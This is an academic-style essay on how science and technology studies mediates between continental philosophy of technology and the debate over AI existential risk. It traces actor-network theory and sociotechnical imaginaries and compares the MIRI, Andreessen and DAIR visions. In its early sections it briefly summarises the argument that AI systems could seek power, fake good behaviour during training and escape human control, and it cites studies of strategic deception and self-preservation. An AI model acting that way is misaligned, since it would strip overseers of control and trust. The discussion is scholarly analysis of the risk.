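# Science and technology studies between continental philosophy and the debate on AI risk

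## What science and technology studies is, and what it might connect

Science and technology studies (STS) is the empirical study of how people produce, come to accept, and govern scientific knowledge and technologies. The sociologists, historians, anthropologists and philosophers who practise it usually work from particular cases, such as a disputed experiment, a laboratory or a safety regulator. Since about 2015, and in greater numbers since 2023, some of them have written about artificial intelligence, including about the claim that AI could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future.

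Many of the ideas used in science and technology studies (STS) began in continental philosophy. This term covers the mainly French and German traditions that run from phenomenology (the description of experience as people live it) and hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation) to critical theory and post-structuralism, which examine how power shapes society and knowledge. Continental philosophers were writing about the dangers of technology well before anyone was called an AI safety researcher, a person who works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI by technical or policy means. The two groups argue in very different ways and may not be worried about the same thing, but STS might connect them.

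### What continental philosophers of technology claim

Much of the older writing on technology falls under what the philosopher Carl Mitcham called "humanities philosophy of technology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes its representatives as scholars from the humanities or social sciences, mostly with little first-hand knowledge of engineering, who treated technology as a single phenomenon (a "black box") and asked how it affects freedom, politics or morality. They usually judged its effects to be negative. Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), held that modern technology is fundamentally a way of revealing the world, in which rivers, forests and eventually human beings appear only as stock available for further use. Jacques Ellul, a French legal scholar who published his main book on the subject the same year, used "technique"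 to mean every method people adopt for the sake of efficiency, from machines to management. He argued that technique had begun to grow by its own logic and to bend human purposes to it. *Technique and Control* traces this thesis through his later work.

This group fits only loosely within continental philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy declines to equate the two, partly because the critical theory of the Frankfurt School does not seem to fit the contrast between continental and analytic philosophy, and Heidegger himself denied that he was offering a philosophy of technology. The group's pessimism later gave way to a more neutral view in the work of Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who both drew on Heidegger and came to see technologies as mediating between people and the world.

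Heidegger's essay also gives reason for caution about using it to support AI safety. He wrote that the threat has already reached human beings in the way they understand themselves and everything around them, and does not come "in the first instance" from machines that might kill them. He added that the will to master technology becomes more urgent "the more technology threatens to slip from human control", and asked what becomes of that will if technology is more than a means. On this view, a research programme for keeping AI under control looks like another expression of the will to mastery that needs questioning.

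### The argument that AI could end human control

AI safety researchers worry about machines slipping from control in a much more literal sense, but the two literatures share an ancestor in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), where a country has banned machines for fear that they would improve until they replaced humankind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the book as a turning point towards a critical view of technology. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, also cited it the one time he wrote about losing control of machines.

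*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a compact version of the modern argument. Developers are building ever more capable AI systems, and many of these will act as though they were pursuing goals. There is no widely accepted method for making sure these goals are the ones people intend. A system with other goals may prefer a world in which it is in charge instead of humanity. As these systems outgrow people's ability to notice or even understand bad behaviour, oversight gives less assurance, and a system might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. People could then permanently lose control.

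Newcomers tend to doubt that an agent with odd goals would seek power. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, restate the usual answer, which is that an agent will probably get further with any goal if it has more resources, stays in operation and keeps others from interfering. On this argument, an agent that pursues its goals strongly enough can be expected to seek all three. The argument does not require the agent to be malicious or conscious.

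Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Control is separate from alignment, since developers might restrain a misaligned system with other safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that began with the governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive on the margins of a world it no longer runs. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which is broad enough to cover such an outcome.

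The evidence for the argument is uneven. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 empirical studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the risk "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, especially that the experiments took place in artificial settings. The phrase is not an estimate of probability. The models studied also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. According to Computer Weekly, Bengio and colleagues thought in early 2026 that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control and that there was too little evidence to say when or how later ones might.

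Opponents mostly contest the forecasts and the causal steps. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk into separate premises. Two of the guests were Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for any single actor to gain a lasting advantage. The study covers only one podcast and captures only the reasons that speakers express, but it suggests which parts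 of the argument a critic would have to challenge.

### Where STS came from and how it works

STS developed around the question of how scientists come to agree. Its best-known early stimulus was Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). After it, according to *What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, scholars began to see scientific facts as products of investigations that social conditions shape. Williams (2016), in *Still growing strong*, traces the University of Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit to a 1964 initiative to broaden the education of science undergraduates. According to the university, David Edge, Barry Barnes, David Bloor and, a little later, Steven Shapin developed methodological symmetry there. This rule, now the field's most disputed, holds that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause.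 The field acquired its institutions in the 1970s, with a programme at Stanford in 1971 and an international society in 1975. According to Stanford's STS program, more than 1,500 scholars attend the society's annual meetings.

According to Sismondo's *An Introduction to Science and Technology Studies* (2010), the initials STS once stood for two different things. Science and Technology Studies was a philosophically radical project of understanding science as a social and material activity. Science, Technology, and Society dealt with the social problems that technologies raise and with how to make technology serve democratic and egalitarian ideals. By 2010 the two had blended. STS writing on AI inherits both aims, and readers often have to work out whether an article is explaining why people fear AI or recommending what to do about it.

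Case studies are the field's "bread and butter", in Sismondo's phrase. An STS scholar who hears that technology turns the world into stock will want to know which technology, in whose hands, and how anyone could tell. This attention to particular cases is the field's main correction to the older philosophy, but ideas worked out through the details of one case are hard to state without them. An engineer who asks for the claim in two sentences may get the history of a laboratory instead. Case studies are especially hard to apply to existential risk because no AI system has yet caused an existential catastrophe. Scholars have to study the companies that build the systems, the researchers who test them, and the documents in which people predict disaster instead.

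### Why it looks like a go-between

STS scholars read continental authors and rework their ideas. Two of the field's best-known tools have partly continental origins: actor-network theory, which traces how people and things together bring about an outcome, and the study of sociotechnical imaginaries, the visions of a desirable future that a group shares and builds into its institutions. STS scholars also spend time with the people they write about. Ellul called engineers the high priests of technology, who cherish it but cannot steer it. STS has had a method for checking whether a description like his fits a given group of engineers since the late 1970s, when Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar published a study of daily life in a laboratory.

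STS also has connections to government. The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard is based in a school of government, and the questions it lists for the field include how societies should measure risks and set safety standards. It also lists overcoming the division between the humanities and the natural sciences as an aim of STS, though a teaching programme's account of its own purpose is not evidence of success. STS has limited contact with AI policy. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who has written on science and technology, is one of 24 senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues, but most of the advisers are computer scientists.

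### AI safety and AI ethics

People who worry about AI do not form a single group, which complicates the task of any go-between. AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from advanced systems, including extinction. AI ethics is work on harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit, surveillance, and the mistreatment of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) illustrates the quarrel between the two camps with an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers objected that it dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded the harm the industry was already doing to people.

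Bristow and colleagues trace the dispute partly to how likely each side thinks it is that AI will escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control, while those in AI ethics consider the chance negligible or nil for the foreseeable future. The two fields also have different origins. AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory and draws many of its members from a community motivated by reducing existential risk. AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and STS.

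That ancestry helps to explain why STS scholars have mostly sided with AI ethics. It also affects how safety researchers hear them. People on the safety side have long complained that critics dismiss their concern as fearmongering or a fixation instead of arguing against it. People on the ethics side complain that a small and socially uniform group has taken it upon itself to decide which dangers matter to humanity. An STS article on extinction risk enters this dispute, and its readers have probably already guessed which side the author is on.

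Bristow and colleagues present the two camps as stereotypes, which they spend much of their paper challenging. Members of both camps support many of the same regulations and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and many people belong to neither camp. Even so, official assessments have begun to divide the subject. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, though they kept chapters on labour markets and human autonomy.

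### Three tests

Whether STS has connected continental philosophy with AI safety depends on the answers to three questions about each main STS concept.

One test is whether a continental idea keeps its content in the STS version. A scholar who turns a claim about a whole epoch into a method for studying one laboratory has to drop part of that claim. The idea passes if what remains is still recognisably the philosopher's claim and not just its vocabulary.

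Does it yield a claim about AI risk that an opponent could accept, or could rebut with evidence or argument? Suppose a critic writes that fear of AI serves the interests of AI companies. Evidence could support or undermine that claim, but it wouldn't show whether the fear is justified, because companies can profit from a justified fear too. If Koçak and colleagues are right about where the disagreement lies, a critic who wants to change it has to change somebody's forecast or view of cause and effect, for instance by showing what companies do when a safety test goes badly.

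Citations, published replies and changes of practice can partly show whether AI safety researchers used an idea from science and technology studies or replied to it. If few did, either side may be at fault, and silence is weak evidence that the idea is wrong.

The answers can differ, as a version of Ellul's thesis shows. An STS scholar might argue that competitive pressure will lead firms to hand one decision after another to AI systems until nobody can effectively oversee them. Researchers can test this by checking which decisions firms hand over and whether they ever take them back. The argument keeps Ellul's idea that a system of methods can escape its makers' control even though it has no goals. It drops his larger thesis that the same logic already runs through schools, sport and propaganda, with machines as only one part of it. AI safety researchers already have something close to the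 narrower idea. Uuk and colleagues describe it as passive loss of control, before setting it aside to concentrate on systems that seek power. The resemblance alone doesn't show whether any safety researcher took the idea from Ellul or from an STS scholar who had read him.

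## How continental philosophy became a set of research methods

The French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour laid the basis of actor-network theory in their 1981 essay *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*. They tried to explain how some actors, such as states and corporations, become very large, without assuming that large actors differ in kind from small ones. Their notes give the sources of two of their main terms. "Actant" comes from the linguist A. J. Greimas and "translation" from the philosopher Michel Serres. Few continental borrowings in STS are so clearly documented, though Callon and Latour dropped much of what each term originally meant.

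### Greimas and the actant

Greimas wanted to analyse texts without relying on the reader's intuition or the author's intentions. For stories, he began with the work of the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp, who had described 100 folktales using 31 recurring functions. Greimas condensed these into a much simpler scheme, in which something is missing, a person in authority sends the hero to get it back, and the hero becomes able to do the deed before doing it. He called the participants in such a scheme actants. Høstaker (2005), in *Latour – Semiotics and Science Studies*, quotes the definition that Greimas later gave with Joseph Courtés: "that which accomplishes or undergoes an act, independently of all other determinations". Under this definition, both a prince and a magic ring can be actants.

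Latour saw that this suited a laboratory, where scientists often know what a thing does before they know what it is. His example was Louis Pasteur's 1857 paper on lactic fermentation. Pasteur noticed a grey matter early in his experiments and recorded its effects. A couple of pages later he identified it as something plant-like, similar to brewer's yeast. Greimas's heroes gain their competence before they perform, but Latour, as Høstaker shows, reversed the order for science. The grey matter performed first, and Pasteur then credited it with a nature that could explain the performance.

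Latour dropped most of the story grammar. A stricter follower of Greimas might have read Pasteur's paper as the story of someone who lacks a piece of knowledge and sets out to get it, but that reading puts a human knower at the centre, and Latour wanted to describe people and things in the same terms. He did show a restraint similar to Greimas's. Greimas studied the form of an utterance and left it to others to decide whether what it said was true or right, and Latour similarly described the form of what scientists do and left the substance to them. Høstaker presents this as a parallel and does not claim that Latour took the rule from linguistics. Wherever it came from, the rule makes obvious sense for a student of grammar but has much larger consequences for someone writing about nuclear reactors or AI.

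### Translation, from Serres to Callon

Serres published *La Traduction* in 1974 as the third of five books named after Hermes, the messenger of the Greek gods. He took much of his idea of translation from the philosopher and mathematician Leibniz, the subject of his doctoral thesis. Mercier (2015), in *Introduction to Serres, 'Transdisciplinarity as Relative Exteriority'*, explains that Serres followed Leibniz's mathematical models across philosophy, biology, law and theology. To translate, in this sense, is to show that a structure worked out in one field also holds in another. The book's cases range from the biologist Jacques Monod to the painter Turner, according to the Portobello Bookshop's description of *Hermes III*, the English edition. In the essay on Turner, Serres argued that the fire and steam in his paintings depicted the physics of heat that the engineer Sadi Carnot had set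 out in his theory of engines.

This kind of translation changes what it translates. Lancaster University's *ANT Resource* (2000), an annotated bibliography of actor-network theory, describes Serres's idea as making two things equivalent in a way that is also a betrayal. According to Brown's *In praise of the parasite* (2013), Serres later argued that the betrayal is unavoidable because any message between two parties has to pass through a third thing, a channel or a go-between, which adds noise. The noise can be useful. A listener may learn more from a speaker's hesitations than from the words, though to the speaker the hesitations are only interference.

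This method was demanding because the philosopher had to know both fields well enough to tell whether the structure was preserved between them. Sutherland (2021), in *A Philosophy of Transport*, notes that someone who settles in one region of knowledge misses what passes between regions, while following that passage means never settling anywhere. The method was also hard to teach. In their book of conversations, published in English in 1995, Latour told Serres that even admirers of Serres's books called them beautiful, admitted they had not understood them, and concluded that they were poetry. Serres thanked him and replied that the word "poetry" comes from the Greek for invention.

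Callon took the word "translation" from Serres for his 1980 study of a French project to build an electric car. Engineers at the state electricity company had planned for the car maker Renault to supply bodies for vehicles that ran on other firms' motors and batteries. The plan redefined what Renault was and what its goals should be. In their 1981 essay, Callon and Latour defined translation as "all the negotiations, intrigues, calculations, acts of persuasion and violence" through which one actor gains authority to speak or act for another, a process that has already begun when an actor says "we" on behalf of others.

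Callon's best-known case concerns marine biologists who wanted to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay and needed the cooperation of the fishermen, other scientists and the scallops. *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) presents itself as a new approach to the study of power and divides the biologists' efforts into four steps. Translation still involves betrayal, but betrayal now means that those a spokesman claims to speak for may refuse to follow him. Callon concludes that translation is never complete, and in the bay it failed.

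The STS version keeps the ideas that translation makes unlike things equivalent and that it can go wrong, but it drops the content of the thing translated. Høstaker notes that Serres engaged more with the substance of scientific theories than Latour and his colleagues did, and could use a concept from one field to analyse another. For Serres, a translation succeeds if the structure holds in the new place, whereas for Callon it succeeds if the other actors accept the roles they have been offered. Applying Serres's test requires knowledge of physics or biology, while applying Callon's requires interviews and documents, which is partly why so many people have been able to use it.

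The difference between Serres and Callon would matter to an AI safety researcher. The argument that an agent can get further with almost any goal if it has more resources applies an idealised picture of goal-directed choice to trained machines. A reader of Serres would ask whether that picture still holds for the machines, and what is lost in applying it to them. A reader of Callon would ask how certain researchers came to speak for humanity about the danger, and which governments and companies accepted the roles those researchers gave them. Both are good questions, but STS took up Callon's, and only Serres's bears on whether the argument is sound.

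### Looser debts: rhizomes, power and the imaginary

Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used the word "rhizome", a plant stem that spreads sideways underground and has no main root, for arrangements in which any point may connect with any other. Latour himself compared actor-network theory with the rhizome. In *On recalling ANT* (Latour, 1999), he found fault with the words "actor", "network" and "theory", and with the hyphen. "Network", he wrote, had once meant what "rhizome" meant, a series of transformations that the usual terms of social theory could not capture. Since the arrival of the World Wide Web, people had taken it to mean the instant transport of unchanged information, the opposite of what he and his colleagues had intended. He also saw some merit in the sociologist Michael Lynch's suggestion that the approach should be called "actant-rhizome ontology", though he doubted that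 anyone would have liked such an awkward name.

This is weaker evidence of borrowing than the notes of 1981. Latour was looking back after eighteen years, and he compared the two words without saying that he took one from the other. Brown connects actor-network theory to Deleuze and Guattari more cautiously, by placing both in a line of thought that runs back to Spinoza and Leibniz and tries to bypass Kant. Writers in this line refuse to sort the world in advance into subjects and objects, or into people who act and structures that constrain them. If actor-network theory did borrow from Deleuze and Guattari, it left out a great deal. They developed the rhizome in a work subtitled *Capitalism and Schizophrenia*, but Harman (2016), in *Latour, Bruno (1947–2022)*, describes actor-network theory as a method of avoiding abstract terms such as "capitalism".

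Michel Foucault's influence is wide and hard to define. He argued that power and knowledge produce each other. For example, a prison or school that watches and examines people also creates the categories experts then use to understand them. According to Lancaster University, a 1990 paper by Latour on maps, printed tables and drawings echoes this idea. Such things keep their shape as they travel, so an office that collects enough of them can act on places its staff have never seen. Foucault had also made the panopticon, a prison design in which one guard could see every cell, an emblem of discipline in general. Latour did not keep this sense of a whole society under watch. He preferred the word "oligopticon" for the places where people sum up the world in accounts or statistics, and he stressed how small and local those places are. STS scholars who follow him look for the specific offices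 where people compile such figures.

The study of sociotechnical imaginaries has a different continental forerunner, Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-born philosopher who worked in Paris. He held that a society creates its meanings from its imaginary, and that these meanings do not derive from anything earlier. *Imagined Social Collectives*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, quotes him on the imaginary: "What we call 'reality' and 'rationality' are its works." On this view, a society cannot check its imaginary against the facts, because the imaginary determines what counts as a fact.

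Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, brought the idea into STS with a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Their references include Castoriadis and Foucault's book on the prison. An earlier funding proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, cites Castoriadis in half a sentence, for the point that imagination helps produce the shared meanings through which people interpret social reality. Another half-sentence cites Benedict Anderson, a historian of nationalism, on how imagination makes people feel that they belong to a political community. The proposal cites the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai and the philosopher Charles Taylor for the idea that imagining is an organised social practice. The term "sociotechnical imaginaries" elaborates on "technoscientific imaginaries", which came from the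 American anthropologist George Marcus.

Jasanoff and colleagues' concept of the imaginary had many sources, so it was unlikely to preserve Castoriadis's claim intact. He held that the imaginary creates reality and rationality, and a researcher could not find such a thing in a ministry's files. Jasanoff and colleagues proposed to look for imaginaries in government reports, hearings and court decisions, and to compare them across countries. This method assumes that an observer can stand far enough outside a national imaginary to describe it. The idea became usable in research but lost its most radical part. Harvard's programme claims only that works like Castoriadis's can be read as precedents, and the evidence supports little more than that.

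### How French thought reached Britain as fieldwork

Andrew Barry's *Networks*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, explains why British readers met these ideas in the form of case studies. Barry begins with the historian Perry Anderson's complaint in 1968 that Britain had never produced a great sociologist. From the 1970s British academics filled the gap by importing European theory, but they tended to leave out the research that came with it. Foucault had insisted on detail in his history of the prison, yet Barry writes that people in Britain could read him as a general theorist of power whose historical material was of no particular interest, and then complain that he had forgotten about the media.

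Actor-network theory escaped this treatment because hardly anyone saw it as social theory. It arrived as a contribution to science studies, then a small field that included the Edinburgh sociologists of knowledge and a group of Marxists around the *Radical Science Journal*. Callon and Latour disagreed with both. Many readers also misunderstood its main terms, taking an actor to be an individual person and a network to be that person's contacts. Barry explains the intended meaning with a drug molecule, which behaves differently as a pure substance, as part of a tablet and in a patient's body. Its properties depend on what it is connected to, and a drug company has to manage those connections as well as the chemistry.

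In Barry's account, the first people in Britain to really take up actor-network theory were social anthropologists, who were used to the idea that new theory comes out of fieldwork. Marilyn Strathern, who had worked in Papua New Guinea, had no difficulty accepting non-human actors. Barry's account is partly a defence of this tradition, but it does explain how work that contained so much French philosophy came to look so empirical. Students could learn the method from Callon's study of scallops without reading Serres.

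Philosophy returned to Latour's work in the 1990s. Barry describes an "ontological turn" in which Latour became less interested in how people establish facts and more interested in what kinds of thing exist. The influences Barry names are Isabelle Stengers, a Belgian philosopher of science, and A. N. Whitehead, an English mathematician turned philosopher who described the world as made of processes. The term "actor-network" almost vanished from Latour's writing for a time. By then, many people had learned actor-network theory as a way of doing case studies, and they didn't particularly need Whitehead's philosophy to use it.

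### The sources that are not continental

Harman lists four main influences on Latour: Greimas, Whitehead, the American pragmatist William James, and Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* gave the 1981 essay its title. Only Greimas belongs to the continental tradition in the usual sense.

Continental philosophy had even less influence outside actor-network theory. Barry Barnes and David Bloor, two of the Edinburgh scholars behind methodological symmetry, drew heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was born in Vienna but did his most influential work at Cambridge. Wittgenstein had argued that a rule cannot by itself settle how people are to apply it in a new case. Bloor concluded that the habits of a community must settle it, which made rule-following a subject for sociology. The Edinburgh group did not welcome their French colleagues' attempt to treat scallops and fishermen alike, and Latour counts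 Bloor among his harshest critics.

Performativity, now one of the most common ideas in STS writing about predictions, comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. He pointed out that saying certain sentences performs an action. For example, a person with the authority to name a ship does so by saying "I name this ship" in the right ceremony. Austin first distinguished such utterances from statements, which describe the world and can be true or false. STS scholars, following Callon's work on markets in the late 1990s, use "performative" for statements that help to bring about what they describe, as when traders adopt an economist's formula and prices move towards it. The meaning of the term changed as much as that of Serres's "translation" did. Naming a ship takes effect immediately, by convention, whereas the economist's formula works by changing how people behave, and may fail to do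 so. An advantage of the STS version is that researchers can look for evidence of this effect.

American ethnomethodology, founded by Harold Garfinkel, is the study of the methods by which ordinary people make sense of a situation and keep it orderly. It shaped how STS researchers work more than any philosopher did. *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar's 1979 laboratory study, drew on both ethnomethodology and the study of signs, according to Lancaster University. Latour even called actor-network theory another way of being faithful to ethnomethodology's insights, above all that people know what they are doing and the researcher has to learn it from them. The American and continental traditions overlap. Garfinkel had read the phenomenologists, and Barry traces the wider American tradition of small-scale sociology partly to a Frenchman, Gabriel Tarde, whose influence its members did not acknowledge.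 Still, STS is more than continental philosophy with fieldwork added, because an Anglo-American habit of close observation largely determined how its French concepts developed.

### Whether the case study removed the verdict

Critics of STS can say that its scholars, by studying one laboratory or one electric car at a time, stopped judging modern technology as a whole, as the philosophers had. Some of the evidence supports them. Callon's first principle in the scallop study is agnosticism, meaning impartiality between the parties to a controversy. Høstaker quotes Latour describing his own approach as "laissez-faire sociology", in which the actors judge matters of substance for themselves. And scholars whose method avoids large abstractions lack the words to say, with Heidegger, that technology turns the world into stock.

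The charge nevertheless gets the order of events wrong. Heidegger and Ellul judged technology as a whole, but "actant" comes from Greimas and "translation" from Serres. Greimas made no such judgement, and Serres had already argued against making one. In the passage of *La Traduction* that Mercier translates, Serres lists four places from which philosophers have tried to rule over science without doing any. Some look down on it from above, as Greek metaphysicians did. Others, from Descartes to Husserl and his followers, dig beneath it and ask what it rests on. The thinkers of the Enlightenment stand in front and announce where it is going. Heirs of Marx, Nietzsche and Freud go behind it to find out who controls it. Serres complains that philosophers in these positions can never be wrong, whereas scientists take risks and can be. His remedy was to stop speaking about science and "simply to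 speak science".

Actor-network theory took both its vocabulary and its suspicion of verdicts from a continental philosopher. According to Barry, sociologists of science turned to case studies to get away from philosophers of science, whose general accounts of scientific method had lost touch with what scientists did. The sociologists were not reacting against pessimists about technology.

The charge holds better for Foucault and Castoriadis, whose claims about whole societies STS scholars did narrow. But some in the field wanted to return to the larger scale. Jasanoff and colleagues complained of the "micro-focus" of much work in their own field, and designed their project to weigh the trade-offs that nations make. Latour also moved toward larger claims. By 1999 he was writing that modern people had made one tangled settlement about nature, the mind, politics and God, and that scholars would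 have to take on all of it at once. His subject, though, was how moderns divide up the world, rather than what machines do to them.

Defenders of the method reply that its purpose was to get rid of the verdict. Latour wrote that actor-network theory was meant to undermine sociologists who behave like legislators and suppose that forces only they can see drive everybody else. This is a strong reply to someone like Ellul. If a philosopher says that engineers serve a logic they cannot see, nothing an engineer says will count as evidence, whereas a fieldworker has to listen to what engineers say.

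But a researcher who learns only from the actors will also miss what they miss. According to a summary by Lancaster University, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star objected that the studies of the 1980s tended to follow the strategies of the powerful and paid less attention to people whom the resulting arrangements did not fit. Latour admitted that his own vocabulary had too often displaced that of the people he described. AI poses a further difficulty because many of the actors make claims about the future of humanity as a whole. A fieldworker who leaves the judgement to them will find that they disagree, and the method gives no way to decide which of them is right.

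## Sociotechnical imaginaries: AI catastrophe as a shared vision of the future

People who argue about whether AI will end human control often also disagree about what kind of future is worth having. STS scholars study this second disagreement through the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries. Jasanoff and Kim introduced the concept in 2009 to compare nations, and Jasanoff redefined it in *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a collection she and Kim edited in 2015. She defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted in Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, *Shaping the future*, 2025). Under this definition, the visions draw on shared ideas of social life and social order. Advances in science and technology are supposed to make that order possible, and the order in turn supports further advances.

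The 2015 version also extended the concept from nations to other organised groups, such as companies, social movements and professional societies. Scholars could hardly have applied the concept to the people who warn about AI without that change.

### The parts of the definition

An imaginary has to be held collectively, though it may begin with one person. Matthew Paskins, reviewing *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, describes a chapter on Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician. Rhodes's personal vision of mines, farms and buildings that kept races apart grew into a collective one that supplied the infrastructure of a racist state. The STS scholar Stephen Hilgartner calls visions that only a small elite holds so far "vanguard visions". Nobody has fixed the point at which a vanguard vision becomes an imaginary. Carrigan (2021),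 in *The voyages of concepts*, finds it unclear what makes something a single imaginary and who possesses it.

Institutions stabilise a vision when they build it into laws, budgets and routines. Expert support does not guarantee this. Hendriks and colleagues cite a study of Sweden, where technical experts and some policymakers backed technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the vision behind them never caught on more widely.

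"Publicly performed" means that people act out the vision in front of others. Paskins reports that when officials in Rwanda opened a telecentre, schoolchildren sang and put on a comic sketch about how computers would change their lives. Such a performance need not be performative in the STS sense of helping to bring about what it describes.

*The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, distinguishes imaginaries from policy agendas, which are more explicit and more goal-directed. It describes imaginaries as "not mainly defined by discourse" but often associated with the active use of state power. By this standard, a manifesto may contribute to an imaginary but cannot establish one on its own.

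### From documents to an imaginary

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, show how a researcher can identify an imaginary in a set of documents. They collected 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, mostly official AI strategies, along with a speech by President Macron and a web page. They first read everything closely and noted recurring themes, regardless of country. They then grouped the themes into four building blocks: the inevitability of AI, its necessity, uncertainty, and leadership. Finally, they worked out how the blocks formed a story and what future each country's story led to.

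The story was much the same everywhere. In this story, AI is arriving as a revolution that nobody can stop, and rival countries are racing to exploit it, so the nation must join in. Nobody knows how things will turn out, so the nation also needs strong leaders to steer. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the call for strong leaders fits badly with the first claim, because it is hard to see what leaders could change about a revolution that nobody can stop.

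The governments imagined widely different futures with AI. The German government wanted AI for manufacturing and tied it to liberal values such as self-determination. Macron promised a humanist AI that would serve medicine and clean transport. The Trump administration spoke of empowering American workers by removing barriers to industry. The Chinese government hoped to use AI to detect changes in the public's psychology early and maintain social stability.

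The comparison makes this persuasive. All four governments had roughly the same technology in view, so the differences between their hopes must come from something else, such as their politics. The same reasoning doesn't work for what they had in common. Four governments might all treat AI as inevitable because they picked up the same story, or because competition between states really does make it hard for any one of them to stop. We can't tell which explanation is right by reading their strategies.

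Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that governments help to create the futures they describe by backing them with money and rules, and that this may lock a country into its chosen path. They expect resistance and setbacks. The lock-in remains a prediction, since they analysed the language of the strategies and not the spending that followed.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a second study, in which Bakiner (2023) examined 302 responses from outside government to the draft of the EU's AI Act. Within this one consultation, Bakiner found competing imaginaries of what AI is and how it relates to society, how far law can or should guide technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene in scientific debates. Groups of respondents described the problems with AI differently, and they disagreed with the lawmakers about what form legal oversight should take.

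### Three texts about the risks of AI

Oldenburg and Papyshev built on both studies to examine AI risk itself. They compared one text from each of three groups: people who warn of existential risk, "accelerationists" who want AI developed as fast as possible, and critical scholars who concentrate on the harm AI is already doing. For the first group, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which they describe as the largest and most established organisation concerned with existential risk. The accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. For the critical scholars, they chose the research philosophy published in 2022 by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a well-known organisation in critical AI research.

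They examine each text with the same questions. What will the future look like? Who wins and who loses? Which values matter? Does AI continue the history of technology or break with it? Can people still change its course?

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Misaligned superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity unless states act | Growth brings abundance, perhaps even among the stars | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can refuse harmful systems |
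| Social order and values | Laboratories do not take the danger seriously, and all of humanity stands to lose | Entrepreneurs drive progress, and regulators and sceptics obstruct it | Communities help to design research and receive pay for their part in it |
| Science and technology | AI takes over invention and outpaces human understanding | More technology can solve any material problem | The needs of communities should guide research, and markets and hype should not |
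| Human agency | States have a short time to agree on an "off switch" | Free markets bring prosperity if governments keep out of the way | Grassroots action can change a course that otherwise entrenches inequality |

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main conclusion, which concerns the last row, is that all three texts present AI's course as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each text recommends. MIRI's remedy is a global agreement to halt or strictly control development, Andreessen's is unregulated innovation, and DAIR's is a redistribution of power over research. Each text makes the future depend on one drastic intervention, and Oldenburg and Papyshev think this narrows the range of policies governments consider.

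Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three "deterministic", which is too strong. A person who says that a dam will burst unless engineers open the gates assumes that the engineers can prevent it. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a window for action and that DAIR openly rejects determinism. They also quote almost nothing from the texts when they discuss this dimension, so readers have to take the interpretation largely on trust.

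A weaker finding is more plausible, namely that each text offers one kind of remedy and treats the others as useless or harmful. Policymakers who believed such a text could well consider a narrower range of policies. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether the other remedies work.

Oldenburg and Papyshev look briefly at several governments to show that such visions already affect policy. The AI Act sorts many uses of AI into levels of risk in advance, which in their view assumes that the risks will stay the same from one setting to another. President Biden's 2023 executive order based regulation on the amount of computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which they think assumes that larger models are more dangerous. These are fair criticisms of the policies. But Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they do not know whether the ideas reach policymakers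 through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they leave this to future interviews.

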